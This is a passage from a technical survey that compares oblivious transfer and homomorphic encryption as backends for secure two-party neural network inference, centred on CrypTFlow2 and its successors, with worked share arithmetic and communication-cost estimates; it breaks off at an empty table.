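# Oblivious transfer and homomorphic encryption as backends for secure two-party neural network inference on local and wide-area networks

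## The problem and the two cryptographic tools

Secure two-party inference is a cryptographic protocol that lets a client with a private input and a server with a private neural network compute the network's output together without seeing each other's data. The client learns the prediction and the server learns nothing. These protocols keep every intermediate number split between the two machines, and use the split numbers to compute large matrix products and comparisons, such as whether a number is negative. A designer can compute the matrix products with either oblivious transfer (OT) or homomorphic encryption (HE). OT sends more data than HE but needs less computation, so which is faster depends on the neural network and the connection between the machines.

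*Gazelle* (Juvekar, Vaikuntanathan and Chandrakasan, 2018) illustrates the problem with a hospital that has trained a network to recognise diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from retinal images. The hospital wants to sell predictions to a client who has such an image. If the hospital gives the network away, it loses its product, and the weights (the network's learned numbers) may reveal details of the patients whose images were used in training. If the client uploads the image, they give up medical data, and the hospital takes on a legal risk if that data leaks. Some systems avoid these problems by adding a third party that must not collude with either side. *CrypTFlow2* (Rathee, Rathee and colleagues, 2020), which describes an inference system from Microsoft Research, calls that assumption "untenable". *SecONNds* (2025) also uses only two parties, the user and the service provider.

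### What each side learns

The usual definition of security compares the protocol with an imaginary arrangement in which both parties give their data to a trusted third party, who runs the network and gives the client the answer. The protocol is secure if its messages reveal nothing to either party beyond what the third party would have returned. Liu, Juuti and colleagues use this definition in *Oblivious Neural Network Predictions via MiniONN transformations*. They assume that the parties are semi-honest, as do Juvekar and colleagues and Rathee and colleagues. A semi-honest party follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. The guarantee therefore covers a curious administrator who reads the server's logs, but not a client who sends malformed messages to extract the weights.

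The client learns more than the prediction. Rathee and colleagues treat the architecture, meaning the arrangement of the layers, as public and protect only the weights. They also use sample data to tune the bit width, the number of bits used for each value, and acknowledge that the chosen width leaks a little about the weights. Gazelle's protocol hides more, since the client can see the number of layers and the size of each, but not the filter sizes or which layers are convolutions. Hiding the number and size of the layers takes extra computation, because the server must pad layers or add dummy ones. The choice of tool slightly affects privacy as well as speed, because the HE version of CrypTFlow2 can also hide filter sizes and layer types, while OT-based tools reveal them. The server learns nothing about the image except its size.

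These cryptographic tools cannot stop the predictions themselves from revealing information. Liu and colleagues point out that a client who sends enough queries can build a near copy of the model or infer what was in the training set. Their remedy is for the server to limit how many requests each client may make.

### Splitting a number in two

Additive secret sharing splits a number into two random-looking parts, one per party, that add up to it modulo a fixed number. Weights and pixel values are usually fractions, so the parties first scale them up and round them to integers. Real systems often work modulo 2^32, but this example uses 256. Suppose the client has a pixel value x = 25. It draws a random number, say 200, keeps it, and sends the server 25 − 200 = −175, which is 81 modulo 256. The server was equally likely to receive 81 whatever the pixel value was, because each possible value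 matches exactly one random draw. A second value, y = 10, gets its own shares.

| Value | Client's share | Server's share | Sum modulo 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 25 | 200 | 81 | 25 |
| y = 10 | 90 | 176 | 10 |
| x + y | 34 | 1 | 35 |
| 3x | 88 | 243 | 75 |

Each party computed the third row by adding its own two shares, and the fourth by multiplying its own share of x by 3. Adding shared values, or multiplying one by a constant that both parties know, therefore requires no communication and very little computation.

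A problem arises when only the server knows the weight 3. The server can compute 3 × 81 = 243 alone. The other part, 3 × 200, multiplies the server's secret weight by the client's secret share, and neither party may send its number to the other. Every matrix product in the network reduces to many of these mixed terms, and OT and HE are two ways of computing them.

### Oblivious transfer and homomorphic encryption

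Oblivious transfer is a protocol in which a receiver gets one of several messages and the sender does not learn which. Suppose a server whose weight is 3 picks the random number 40 and offers the messages 40 and 43. A client whose secret bit is 1 takes the second message and gets 43, without seeing the 40. The server keeps −40. The two now hold shares that add up to 43 − 40 = 3, which is the bit times the weight. If the bit were 0, the client would take 40 and the shares would add up to 0. Multiplying by a larger number takes one such transfer for each of its bits.

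Homomorphic encryption lets one party compute on data it cannot read. In the example above, the client encrypts its share, 200, and sends the ciphertext to the server. Without the decryption key, the server multiplies the ciphertext by 3, subtracts a random 50, and sends the result back. The client decrypts it and gets 38, since 3 × 200 − 50 = 550, which is 38 modulo 256. The server adds its 50 to the 243 it computed alone and gets 37 modulo 256. The two results add up to 75, the product of 3 and the pixel value 25, but neither party knows that product.

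A single OT is slow if the parties run it with public-key cryptography, which needs no shared secret. OT extension removes most of that computation by turning a few slow OTs, typically 128, into millions of fast ones with symmetric cryptography. The parties must still exchange a lot of data. In the variant that Rathee and colleagues use for multiplication, one transfer of a 32-bit number takes 128 + 32 = 160 bits of communication, and a matrix product needs an enormous number of transfers. HE, by contrast, needs minimal communication but is four to six orders of magnitude slower than ordinary computation, according to Garimella, Ghodsi and colleagues (2023) in *Characterizing and Optimizing End-to-End Systems for Private Inference*.

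HE is also efficient only in bulk. Modern schemes pack thousands of numbers into one ciphertext and process them together, so a nearly empty ciphertext wastes most of the work. MP-SPDZ is a widely used library for secure computation. Its documentation, which accompanies the code of *Actively Secure Polynomial Evaluation from Shared Polynomial Encodings* (2024), recommends OT for smaller tasks for this reason.

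### A different tool for each layer

A neural network for images mostly alternates between linear and nonlinear layers. A linear layer computes a matrix product or a convolution, in which a small filter slides over the image and produces weighted sums. A nonlinear layer applies a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, or pooling, which often keeps the largest value in each neighbourhood. The linear layers contain nearly all the weights, and the nonlinear layers consist of comparisons.

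Multiplications and comparisons grow differently with layer size. A fully connected layer with 784 inputs and 128 outputs takes 784 × 128 = 100,352 multiplications, but the ReLU after it handles only 128 numbers. Juvekar and colleagues based their design on this difference. With HE, a linear layer's traffic depends on the number of inputs and outputs, here 912, rather than the 100,352 multiplications. HE offers no similar benefit for comparisons, because the schemes in question can only add ciphertexts and multiply them by known numbers.

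Secret sharing lets the parties combine oblivious transfer and homomorphic encryption. In the protocols of Rathee and colleagues, the parties start each layer with shares of its input and end with shares of its output. The method used inside one layer therefore doesn't affect the next, provided both layers use the same modulus or the parties convert the shares between the two moduli. After the last layer, the server sends its share of the result to the client, who adds the two shares.

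A hybrid protocol uses HE for linear layers and OT for nonlinear ones. *An Efficient Private GPT Never Autoregressively Decodes* (2025) describes this division as typical for language models, with OT as the building block for comparisons. However, *UFO* (2026) still uses OT for linear layers in networks whose weights have only a few bits, where each product needs fewer transfers.

### What a link costs, and what can happen beforehand

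Communication volume is the total data both parties send in one inference, and bandwidth is the amount of data the link carries per second. Volume divided by bandwidth gives the time needed to send the data over a fully used link. A round is one message in one direction that must arrive before the other party can continue. Round-trip time is the time for a message to reach the other party and a reply to return, so each round adds about half of it, however short the message. Protocols reduce the number of rounds by running many operations in parallel, so a million OTs can share the same few rounds.

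A LAN is a fast local link with round trips under a millisecond, and a WAN is a slower long-distance link with round trips of tens of milliseconds. Rathee and colleagues measured on a LAN with 377 megabytes per second and a 0.3-millisecond round trip, and on a transatlantic WAN with 40 megabytes per second and an 80-millisecond round trip. If a protocol sends 1 gigabyte in 100 rounds, each a message in one direction, the data takes about 2.7 seconds on their LAN and the rounds add 15 milliseconds. On their WAN, the data takes 25 seconds and the rounds add 4 seconds. Mohassel and Zhang, in *SecureML*, used a WAN between the two coasts of the United States with a similar delay, 72 milliseconds, but only 9 megabytes per second. Sending the same gigabyte there would take nearly two minutes, so a running time on a WAN means little without the bandwidth.

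The parties can do much of the work before the client has an image. In the HE example above, the client's 200 and the server's 50 were random and did not depend on the pixel, so the parties could have done the whole encrypted exchange in advance. This is the offline phase. In the online phase, once the client has the pixel, it sends 25 − 200 (that is, 81), and the server computes 3 × 81 + 50 with ordinary arithmetic. *Delphi* (Mishra, Lehmkuhl and colleagues, 2020) arranges its linear layers this way with HE. *UFO* describes the same arithmetic with OT in the offline phase, so the split gives neither tool an advantage.

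Garimella and colleagues warn against ignoring the offline phase. Earlier work had timed single inferences, but they simulated requests arriving one after another and found that the preparation, which took minutes of computation, often ran while the client was waiting. It also required the client to store tens of gigabytes for a protocol like Delphi's. A busy server has to account for this, though one with a single request a day can ignore it. Two systems are comparable only if both report total time or both report online time.

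### The question in 2020

Mohassel and Zhang had already compared the two tools in 2017 in SecureML, a system for training models on data split between two non-colluding servers. Its offline phase prepared random products with either OT or HE. The following results are for the offline phase of a linear regression on 10,000 samples with 1,000 features each.

| Tool | LAN | WAN | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|
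| OT | 80 s | 4,097 s | 19 GB |
| HE | 1,601 s | 1,627 s | 100 MB |

OT was twenty times faster than HE on the LAN and two and a half times slower on the WAN, while the HE time hardly changed. The pattern has held up better than the numbers, because SecureML's HE encrypted every value separately, at about 3 milliseconds each. MiniONN, also from 2017, packed 4,096 values into a ciphertext. For the layer with 784 inputs and 128 outputs, that cut the homomorphic multiplications from 100,352 to 25, and the offline time for the whole small network fell from 4.7 seconds to 0.9.

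Rathee and colleagues later wrote that the first systems, meaning SecureML and MiniONN, used OT for convolutions, and that the field then moved to HE. But according to MiniONN's own paper, it used HE to prepare the linear layers offline. The main change came with Gazelle, which ran the linear layers directly under HE during inference. On a network for CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel images, Juvekar and colleagues reported that Gazelle took 3.6 seconds on a LAN and used 0.3 gigabytes of online traffic, compared with 72 seconds and 6.2 gigabytes for MiniONN. Because both systems used HE, this gain is little evidence about how OT compares with HE. Delphi then moved the HE work offline and reported a 22-fold improvement in prediction latency over earlier work.

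This earlier work did not settle whether OT or HE suited large networks better. SecureML compared them on linear regression, using a slow form of HE. Later systems ran on small pictures and computed ReLU with garbled circuits, an older technique in which one party encrypts a whole logic circuit and sends it to the other. Garbled circuits were so slow that they hid the effect of the choice between OT and HE for the linear layers. When Rathee and colleagues timed Delphi on MiniONN's CIFAR-10 network, the nonlinear layers took 30.2 seconds and the linear ones 10.7. Networks for ImageNet, which has 224-by-224-pixel colour pictures in a thousand categories, were at least ten times larger than any in earlier two-party work. Rathee and colleagues write that when they began, it was not clear to them whether HE would give the lowest latency at that scale. They therefore made ReLU much more efficient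 and built the linear layers twice in a single system, once with OT and once with HE.

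## Compiling one network for both backends with CrypTFlow

Rathee and colleagues could build both versions in a single system because they started from CrypTFlow, a compiler that turns an ordinary neural network into a secure protocol. The developer supplies a trained model written in TensorFlow, a machine-learning framework, and gets back a program that the parties can run without anyone writing cryptographic code. *CrypTFlow* (Kumar, Rathee and colleagues, 2019) described the first version. Before CrypTFlow, researchers rewrote each network by hand in a low-level language, which is one reason they tested only small ones.

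The original 2019 CrypTFlow relied mainly on Porthos, a three-party protocol. The third party gives the other two correlated random numbers for multiplication, so that step needs neither OT nor HE, but privacy fails if any two of the three collude. Kumar and colleagues ran ResNet50, a 50-layer ImageNet network, in 25.9 seconds with Porthos, but this is not a two-party result. The compiler could also produce two-party code through an older library, ABY, but a simple logistic regression took 227 milliseconds with ABY, compared with 6.5 with Porthos. CrypTFlow2 kept the compiler and added a two-party library, SCI (Secure and Correct Inference), with an OT version and an HE version.

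### From TensorFlow code to a two-party program

The compiler is called Athos. Kumar and colleagues illustrate it with a logistic regression that recognises handwritten digits. The model multiplies the 784 pixels of an image by a 784-by-10 matrix of weights, adds ten constants and returns the position of the largest result. Athos processes this model in five steps.

1. It runs the model once on a dummy input to record the dimensions of every array, which TensorFlow code doesn't state. It also removes operations that have no effect on the prediction.
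2. It writes the network as a short list of function calls on floating-point numbers. Here these are a matrix product, an addition and a search for the maximum.
3. It converts the floating-point numbers to integers and inserts a truncation, a division by a power of two, after the matrix product.
4. It writes the result in a C-like language that has only integers. The language is EzPC, which Microsoft Research had built earlier for secure computation.
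5. It translates that code into C++ and links it with a cryptographic library.

The interface between the compiler and the cryptography is a short list of functions that work on secret shares, including matrix product, convolution, ReLU, pooling and truncation. A backend is a set of protocols for these functions. Functions that only move data, such as transposing a matrix, need no cryptography, and every backend uses the same code for them. Kumar and colleagues report compile times of about 5 seconds for ResNet50 and 35 seconds for DenseNet121.

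### Fixed-point numbers

TensorFlow computes with floating-point numbers, in which the position of the binary point varies from number to number. Floating-point arithmetic is slow in secure protocols. In a two-party test by Kumar and colleagues, a thousand sequential multiplications took 0.2 seconds with fixed-point numbers and 25 seconds with floating-point numbers.

A fixed-point encoding multiplies every number by 2^s, where s is the scale, and rounds down to an integer. Kumar and colleagues use the example 400.1 × 0.3 + 200.1 × 0.1 = 140.04. At a scale of 12, 2^s is 4,096, so the four numbers become 1,638,809, 1,228, 819,609 and 409, and the sum of the two products is 2,347,677,533. Each product contains the factor 4,096 twice, so the parties divide the sum by 4,096 to restore the scale and get 573,163. Dividing by 4,096 again decodes this as 139.93. The result depends heavily on the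 scale, as these values for 64-bit integers show.

| Scale | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 | 100 |
| 12 | 139.93 |
| 24 | 140.04 |
| 60 | Meaningless, because the numbers overflow |

At a scale of 2, the weight 0.1 rounds down to zero, so the second product becomes zero. A larger scale keeps more digits but needs more bits. A signed 32-bit integer can't exceed 2,147,483,647, so even at a scale of 12 the sum above would overflow, and the parties would read the answer as about −116.

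Numbers with a bit width of ℓ must stay below 2^(ℓ−1), and the product of two numbers with scale s has a scale of 2s until the parties truncate it. The value that the product represents must therefore stay below 2^(ℓ−1−2s). With a scale of 12, this limit is 128 for 32 bits and 4,096 for 37 bits.

Athos truncates once per matrix product, after adding up the individual products, because each truncation loses digits. It uses one bit width and one scale for the whole network. Both parties know the scale, since dividing by a secret power of two would take much more work.

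### Choosing the bit width and scale

In Kumar and colleagues' version, Athos tries every possible scale on a validation set, which is labelled examples held back from training, and keeps the one with the best accuracy. They fixed the bit width at 64. Their protocols truncated by having each party divide its own share without exchanging messages. This occasionally produces a badly wrong number, but a large bit width makes that rare. Rathee and colleagues used exact truncation instead, which allowed smaller bit widths. Their version of Athos tunes both the bit width and the scale on the validation set. Smaller bit widths help the OT backend most, because its traffic for linear layers grows with the square of the bit width.

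Rathee and colleagues report these settings and accuracies for three ImageNet networks, of which SqueezeNet is the smallest. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the network's first guess is right, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which the right answer is among its first five guesses.

| Network | Bit width | Scale | Top-1, original | Top-5, original | Top-1, fixed-point | Top-5, fixed-point |
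|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | 32 | 9 | 55.86% | 79.18% | 55.90% | 79.22% |
| ResNet50 | 37 | 12 | 76.47% | 93.21% | 76.45% | 93.23% |
| DenseNet121 | 32 | 11 | 74.25% | 91.88% | 74.35% | 91.90% |

No accuracy changes by more than 0.1 percentage points. The narrower numbers lose almost no accuracy compared with the 64-bit code of 2019, which used the same scales for ResNet50 and DenseNet121 and reached 76.45% and 74.33%. These accuracies come from running the fixed-point code without encryption, but they also apply to the secure version because the protocols of Rathee and colleagues reproduce the fixed-point result bit for bit.

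The bit width and scale reveal only a little about the weights. If the width is at most 64 bits and the scale is smaller than the width, there are only 2,080 possible pairs, so the choice reveals at most about 11 bits of information about a network with millions of weights. Rathee and colleagues consider the leak similar to that of earlier systems, whose designers also picked these settings to suit the model. A server could avoid the leak by using the same generous settings for every model, but inference would be slower.

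### Two number systems

The two versions of SCI use different moduli. The OT version works modulo 2^ℓ, where ℓ is the bit width. Computers do this arithmetic naturally by dropping the bits that don't fit, and ℓ can be any number, such as the 37 that ResNet50 needs.

The HE version works modulo a prime because of how it packs numbers. It uses the BFV encryption scheme, in which a message is a polynomial with N coefficients, where N is a power of two and at least 8,192 in CrypTFlow2. BFV can treat the polynomial as N separate slots, each holding one number, but this requires the modulus to be a prime of the form 2KN + 1, where K is a positive whole number. For N = 8,192, the prime 65,537 has this form (K = 4), but it is far too small for the three ImageNet networks, because every intermediate result must stay below half the modulus. The HE version therefore needs a prime with roughly as many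 bits as the OT version's numbers.

The modulus also affects the nonlinear layers. With either modulus, the upper half of the range represents negative numbers. Modulo 256, the numbers from 128 to 255 stand for −128 to −1, so the top bit gives the sign. Modulo the prime 257, 128 is positive and 129 stands for −128, so no single bit gives the sign. Finding it therefore takes more work, and Rathee and colleagues calculate that a 32-bit ReLU takes 5,288 bits of communication modulo a prime and 3,298 modulo a power of two. Choosing HE for the linear layers in CrypTFlow2 therefore increases the traffic for each 32-bit ReLU by about 60%.

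| | OT version | HE version |
|---|---|---|
| Modulus | 2^ℓ | A prime of the form 2KN + 1 |
| Linear layers | OT, using the EMP library | HE, using the SEAL library and code from Delphi |
| ReLU, pooling and truncation | OT protocols for 2^ℓ | OT protocols for a prime modulus |
| Order of layers and scale | The same | The same |

This difference comes from slot packing, which not every HE system uses. Cheetah, a 2022 system from Alibaba, places the numbers directly in the polynomial's coefficients, which also works modulo 2^ℓ. It can therefore use HE for linear layers without the overhead that a prime modulus adds to ReLUs.

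### Moving truncation after ReLU

When a ReLU follows a convolution, Athos automatically truncates the convolution's results after the ReLU instead of before it. Exact truncation requires the parties to exchange messages, and it begins with a comparison to find the sign of each secret number. No number is negative after a ReLU, so that comparison is unnecessary. Both orders give the same result, because dividing by a power of two and rounding down never turns a negative number into a positive one or the reverse.

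If the network adds another array between the convolution and the ReLU, Athos first multiplies that array by 2^s, because the convolution's results still have a scale of 2s. Rathee and colleagues describe the saving for truncation modulo 2^ℓ, but their protocol for a prime modulus also begins by finding the sign.

Athos had already made a similar change in 2019. Developers usually apply ReLU before max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each window. Swapping the two gives the same answer with fewer ReLUs. For a 112 × 112 × 64 array and 2-by-2 windows, the swap reduces the number of ReLUs from 802,816 to 200,704. Kumar and colleagues found that it cut communication for this step by more than a factor of three and more than doubled the speed, but they measured this with the three-party protocol.

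The best place for truncation depends on how much computation and communication it needs. Jaguar, an HE-based system (Jeong, Jung and colleagues, 2026), truncates the encrypted numbers before the ReLU by shifting the ciphertexts locally, with no separate protocol. The ReLU can then work on numbers already at the final scale. On three ImageNet networks, Jaguar was 2.07 to 3.72 times faster than Cheetah. The test ran with AVX vector instructions switched off, so the ratio may be different on a normal server.

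### How fair the comparison is

Using the same compiler for both backends removes several differences that would distort a comparison of OT and HE. Both backends run the same network with the same weights and scale, and use the same family of protocols for nonlinear layers. Both also reproduce the same fixed-point result exactly, so neither gains speed by giving up accuracy. Comparing two separately published systems does not guarantee any of this. Delphi, for example, used HE for its linear layers, but it also used 41-bit numbers, garbled circuits for ReLU and approximate truncation. If Delphi were slower than an OT system, any of these could be the reason.

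However, the compiler can't make the OT and HE implementations equally good. Rathee and colleagues started from Delphi's code for HE convolutions, ran it on several processor cores, shrank the ciphertexts and added a better method for filters that move more than one pixel at a time. The time for ResNet50's first convolution fell from 306 seconds to 18 on their LAN, still using HE. Anyone who compared OT with HE before these changes would have blamed HE itself for slow code, and later improvements to either library could change a close result again.

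Another limitation is that the compiler uses one bit width for the whole network, set by the most demanding layer. This adds more overhead to the OT backend than to the HE backend. ResNet50's 37-bit width therefore depends on the compiler's method as well as the network, and OT would perform better in a system that varied the width by layer or retrained the weights to use fewer bits.

### The code today

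Microsoft Research's *EzPC* (2019) is the public repository for Athos, the EzPC language, Porthos and SCI. It also contains later projects, such as SIRNN for recurrent networks, Beacon for training, and code that runs secure computation on graphics processors. The repository provides a setup script that builds all the components, as well as a Docker image. One build option leaves the final output as secret shares instead of revealing it, for parties who want to measure a model's accuracy on private data.

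The repository shows few signs of active maintenance. As of November 2024, the code had last changed on 19 June 2024 and 54 issues were open. Around the same time, mpc-msri's *Pull requests* listed a proposal from 2020 that was still open. Microsoft Research's *EzPC (Easy Secure Multi-party Computation)* (2018), a project page updated in January 2025, presents Orca and Sigma as the most recent work. Sigma uses function secret sharing, which relies on keys prepared in advance, rather than either of SCI's backends. SCI is still useful for repeating the 2020 comparison, but anyone who builds a service on it should expect to maintain the code themselves.

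OpenCheetah, the public code for Cheetah, is the closest replacement. Alibaba's Gemini Lab wrote it as an alternative to SCI with the same interface, so Athos and EzPC can compile networks for it. A team can compile a network once and compare SCI's OT backend with a newer HE backend.

SecretFlow's SPU (Secure Processing Unit) is a broader framework that runs machine-learning programs under several secure protocols, including a two-party one based on Cheetah. It has been maintained more recently than EzPC. SecretFlow updated the SPU repository in October 2025, and release 0.9.5 was on PyPI in February 2026. SPU is a safer starting point than EzPC for a new project in 2026, but its results are not directly comparable with CrypTFlow2's because the two systems use different compilers and number formats.

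## Matrix products and convolutions by oblivious transfer

CrypTFlow2's OT backend builds every linear layer from one operation, which multiplies a weight known only to the server by a number secret-shared between the two parties. The operation takes one OT for each bit of the client's share. A layer repeats the operation for every multiplication, so the data sent per operation largely determines the layer's total communication.

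### One multiplication, bit by bit

Suppose the parties use 4-bit numbers, so they compute modulo 16. The server's weight is 3 and the shared number is 2. The client's share is 11 and the server's is 7, which add up to 18, or 2 modulo 16. The server can compute 3 × 7 on its own, which gives 21, or 5 modulo 16. The parties still need shares of 3 × 11, where the server knows only the 3 and the client knows only the 11.

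In binary, 11 is 1011, or 8 + 2 + 1, so 3 × 11 is 3 × 1 + 3 × 2 + 3 × 8. The client's bits determine which terms appear in the sum. A correlated OT adds or omits one term without revealing the bit. The server, as sender, supplies a difference x and gets a random number r. The client, as receiver, supplies a bit and gets r if the bit is 0, or r + x if it is 1.

| Client's bit | Place value | Server's random number | Possible messages | Client receives | Client's part | Server's part |
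|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 or 12 | 12 | 12 | −9 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 or 7 | 7 | 14 | −8 |
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 or 0 | 1 | 4 | −4 |
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 or 0 | 0 | 0 | −8 |

Each party multiplies its number by the place value and adds up its column. The client gets 30, which is 14 modulo 16, and the server gets −29, which is 3. The server adds the 5 it computed alone and holds 8. The final shares, 14 and 8, add up to 22, which is 6 modulo 16, the product of 3 and 2.

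The four messages get shorter from row to row, with 4, 3, 2 and 1 bits. One bit is enough in the last row because the parties multiply by 8, and modulo 16 the result depends only on whether the number is odd or even. In general, a multiplication with bit width ℓ takes ℓ correlated OTs with an average length of (ℓ + 1)/2 bits, or ℓ(ℓ + 1)/2 bits of messages in total, so the traffic grows with the square of the bit width. The total is 10 bits for 4-bit numbers, 528 for 32-bit numbers and 703 for 37-bit numbers.

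### One OT for a whole column of weights

Each OT also has an overhead of 128 bits. For a single 32-bit multiplication, the 32 OTs would add 4,096 bits of overhead to 528 bits of messages. Matrix products avoid most of this overhead.

Suppose the server's weights form a matrix with M rows and N columns, and the shared inputs form a matrix with N rows and K columns. The parties multiply each input by all M weights in one column of the weight matrix. The client's bits are the same in all M multiplications, so one OT can carry the M messages together, each with its own random mask. Rathee and colleagues give the resulting cost as NKℓ OTs that each carry M(ℓ + 1)/2 bits, instead of MNKℓ OTs that each carry (ℓ + 1)/2 bits. With the overhead, the total in bits is

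NKℓ × (128 + M(ℓ + 1)/2).

The last layer of ResNet50, for example, turns 2,048 inputs into 1,001 outputs, so M = 1,001, N = 2,048 and K = 1. At ResNet50's width of 37 bits, this takes 2,048 × 37 = 75,776 OTs. Each carries 1,001 × 19 = 19,019 bits plus the 128, for a total of 1.45 billion bits, or about 173 MiB. Without the grouping, the layer would take 76 million OTs and 1.3 GiB. With the grouping and 32-bit numbers, it would take 65,536 OTs and about 130 MiB, a quarter less data than with 37 bits.

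Sending 173 MiB takes about half a second on the LAN that Rathee and colleagues used and 4.5 seconds on their WAN. All the correlated OTs in a layer share the same two rounds, so latency adds only about one round trip, or 80 milliseconds on that WAN. Nearly all the data flows from the server to the client, which suits a client on a home connection with faster downloads than uploads. With HE, however, the same layer takes only 0.50 MiB in CrypTFlow2 and 1.83 MiB in the newer *Cheetah*, by Huang, Lu and colleagues.

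### Convolutions as matrix products

The parties can write the weights of each convolution filter as one row of a matrix and the image values under the filter at each position as one column of another. The product of the two matrices contains every output of the convolution, so the OT backend needs no separate protocol for convolutions.

ResNet50's first convolution has 64 filters, each 7 by 7 pixels with 3 colour channels, so M = 64 and N = 147. The filters move two pixels at a time over a padded 230-by-230 image, so K = 112 × 112 = 12,544 positions. The layer therefore needs 118 million multiplications. At 37 bits, the formula gives 68 million OTs and 10.7 GiB of communication, compared with 76 MiB for CrypTFlow2's HE backend.

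The layer has only 9,408 weights, but it sends about sixty times as much data as the last layer of ResNet50, which has about two million. The OT backend's communication depends on the number of multiplications rather than the number of weights, and a convolution uses each weight at every position. The last layer of a network is therefore a poor guide to the network's total communication.

### OT extension and its 128 bits of overhead

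The 128 bits come from OT extension. The standard method, from 2003, is called IKNP after Ishai, Kilian, Nissim and Petrank. It uses XOR, which gives 1 if two bits differ. In a linear layer, with the server as the sender, IKNP works as follows.

1. The server picks a secret string of 128 bits, Δ. The parties run 128 slow OTs with the roles reversed. In each one, the client offers two random seeds and the server receives the one that matches the corresponding bit of Δ.
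2. The client stretches each seed into a long pseudorandom string with one bit for every OT that the parties want. For each of the 128 pairs, it sends the server the XOR of the two long strings and its own list of choice bits.
3. The server combines these with the strings it can compute from its own seeds. For each OT it now has a 128-bit string q, and the client has q if its choice bit is 0, or q XOR Δ if it is 1.
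4. The server hashes both q and q XOR Δ to get two random numbers. The client can compute only one of them, because it doesn't know Δ.

In step 2, the client sends 128 strings with one bit per OT in each, so this step takes 128 bits per OT. For a correlated OT, the server then uses its first random number as r and sends one correction, which turns its second random number into r + x. The client adds the correction if its choice bit is 1 and ignores it otherwise. The correction is as long as the message, so the total is 128 + ℓ bits for an ℓ-bit message.

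### Silent OT

Silent OT, which Boyle and colleagues introduced in 2019, removes almost all of the 128 bits. The parties exchange a little data, then compute millions of random OTs locally. *Ironman* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2025) explains its two stages.

In the first stage, the sender expands a random seed into two strings, each of those into two more, and so on, to build a binary tree. The receiver picks a secret leaf. The parties then run one OT for each level of the tree, which lets the receiver rebuild every leaf except the one it picked. A tree with 4,096 leaves takes twelve of these OTs. The sender then sends one more string, from which the receiver computes the missing leaf XOR Δ. Each leaf now acts as one correlated OT, but the receiver's choice bit is 1 at its secret leaf and 0 at all the others.

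Choice bits that are nearly all 0 are too predictable to hide anything, so in the second stage both parties mix in a smaller stock of ordinary correlated OTs. For each new OT, each party XORs ten entries of the stock, picked by a public random matrix, with the result from the tree. XOR preserves the relation between the two parties' strings, so the parties exchange no further messages in this step.

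The security of the new choice bits rests on the learning parity with noise (LPN) assumption. The assumption is that sums of secret bits look random to an outsider if a few of the sums, at secret positions, are wrong. The few 1s from the trees are these errors. Without them, the server could solve a system of linear equations for the secret bits once it knew enough of the sums. If the server could predict the client's random choice bits, it could read the client's shares from the messages that follow. IKNP does not need LPN, so silent OT adds an assumption.

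The client and server exchange short messages. The client's random choice bit may not match the real bit of its share, so the client sends one bit to tell the server whether to swap the two random numbers. The server then sends its correction as before. Huang and colleagues compare the amount of communication in bits.

| Type of OT | CrypTFlow2 | With silent OT |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated, ℓ-bit message | 128 + ℓ | ℓ + 1 |
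| Two chosen ℓ-bit messages | 128 + 2ℓ | 2ℓ + 1 |
| n chosen ℓ-bit messages (n of 3 or more) | 256 + nℓ | nℓ + log₂ n |

These figures leave out the small amount of traffic needed to produce the random OTs. *SecONNds* reports that its silent OT generated 340 million pairs of random OTs with 17 MiB of traffic, or about 0.2 bits per OT.

Silent OT cuts communication for a one-bit message from 129 bits to 2, which is why it so greatly reduced the communication needed for comparisons in nonlinear layers. It saves little in the last layer of ResNet50, where saving 127 bits on each of the 75,776 OTs removes only 1.1 MiB out of 173, or under 0.7%. The other 171.8 MiB are masked products, which the server has to send whichever method produced the OTs. In the first convolution, each OT serves only 64 weights instead of 1,001, so silent OT would save about 9.5%, but 9.7 GiB would remain.

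### The computing cost of silent OT

Silent OT replaces communication with computation. Lin and colleagues report that it takes more than 4.3 times as much computation as the older method. In the hybrid protocols they profiled, which ran HE on a graphics processor, producing the OTs took 51% to 69% of the total running time. Processor speed limits the tree stage, which performs a great many AES encryptions. The mixing stage does very little arithmetic, but it reads ten entries from random places in memory for each new OT. With more than 2^24 OTs (about 17 million), the stock and the matrix occupy over 900 MB, and memory bandwidth becomes the limit.

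In SecONNds, a software approach, the parties produce the OTs in fixed-size chunks and store them before the client's query arrives. Generating 340 million pairs, enough for one SqueezeNet inference, took 8.3 seconds on 16 threads, more than twice as long as the inference itself.

Ironman is a hardware design that places small processing units next to the memory chips. It has several ways to speed up the two stages:

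- It builds the trees with the cipher ChaCha8, which produces 512 bits at a time where AES produces 128. One call can create four branches instead of one.
- It sorts the memory accesses in the mixing stage so that nearby entries are read together, which is possible because the public matrix stays the same from run to run.
- It lets one unit play both sender and receiver, because the parties usually run OTs in both directions at once.

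Lin and colleagues report 39 to 237 times the OT throughput of a processor using all its threads, and whole inferences that run 2.1 to 3.4 times faster. That speedup is close to the limit. If OT production takes 51% to 69% of the time, removing it completely would make inference 2.0 to 3.2 times faster, so the small excess probably comes from differences between the measurements. Faster OT production would do little for the OT backend's linear layers at 37 bits, where the time goes to sending masked products.

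### Networks with low-bit weights

OT works better for networks whose numbers have only a few bits. Quantisation, which means training or converting a network to use such numbers, can reduce weights to 2 bits and activations, the values that pass between layers, to 4 bits. The sums need more bits. If the weights range from −2 to 1 and the activations from 0 to 15, each product lies between −30 and 15, and a sum of 2,048 products can reach −61,440, which takes 17 bits. In general, a sum needs about as many bits as the weight and activation together, plus the base-2 logarithm of the number of terms.

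The parties must therefore hold the activations in 17-bit shares before the multiplication, and they can't reuse their 4-bit shares directly. For example, they might share the value 3 modulo 16 as 11 and 8. In 17-bit arithmetic, those shares add up to 19. The parties have to compute whether the sum reached 16, without revealing the answer, and subtract 16 if it did. This takes one secure comparison per activation, which is little work compared with the two million multiplications in a layer with 2,048 inputs.

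Small weights help most if the parties swap roles. When the client chooses with the bits of its share, each input takes 17 OTs even if the activation is small, because the share is a random 17-bit number. The server's weights aren't shared and have only 2 bits, so if the server chooses with those bits and the client sends the masked values, each multiplication takes two OTs, with messages of 17 and 16 bits. The following figures apply the same arithmetic to the layer with 2,048 inputs and 1,001 outputs, but omit the conversion of the shares.

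| Numbers | Who chooses | OTs | Messages | Overhead with IKNP | Overhead with silent OT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
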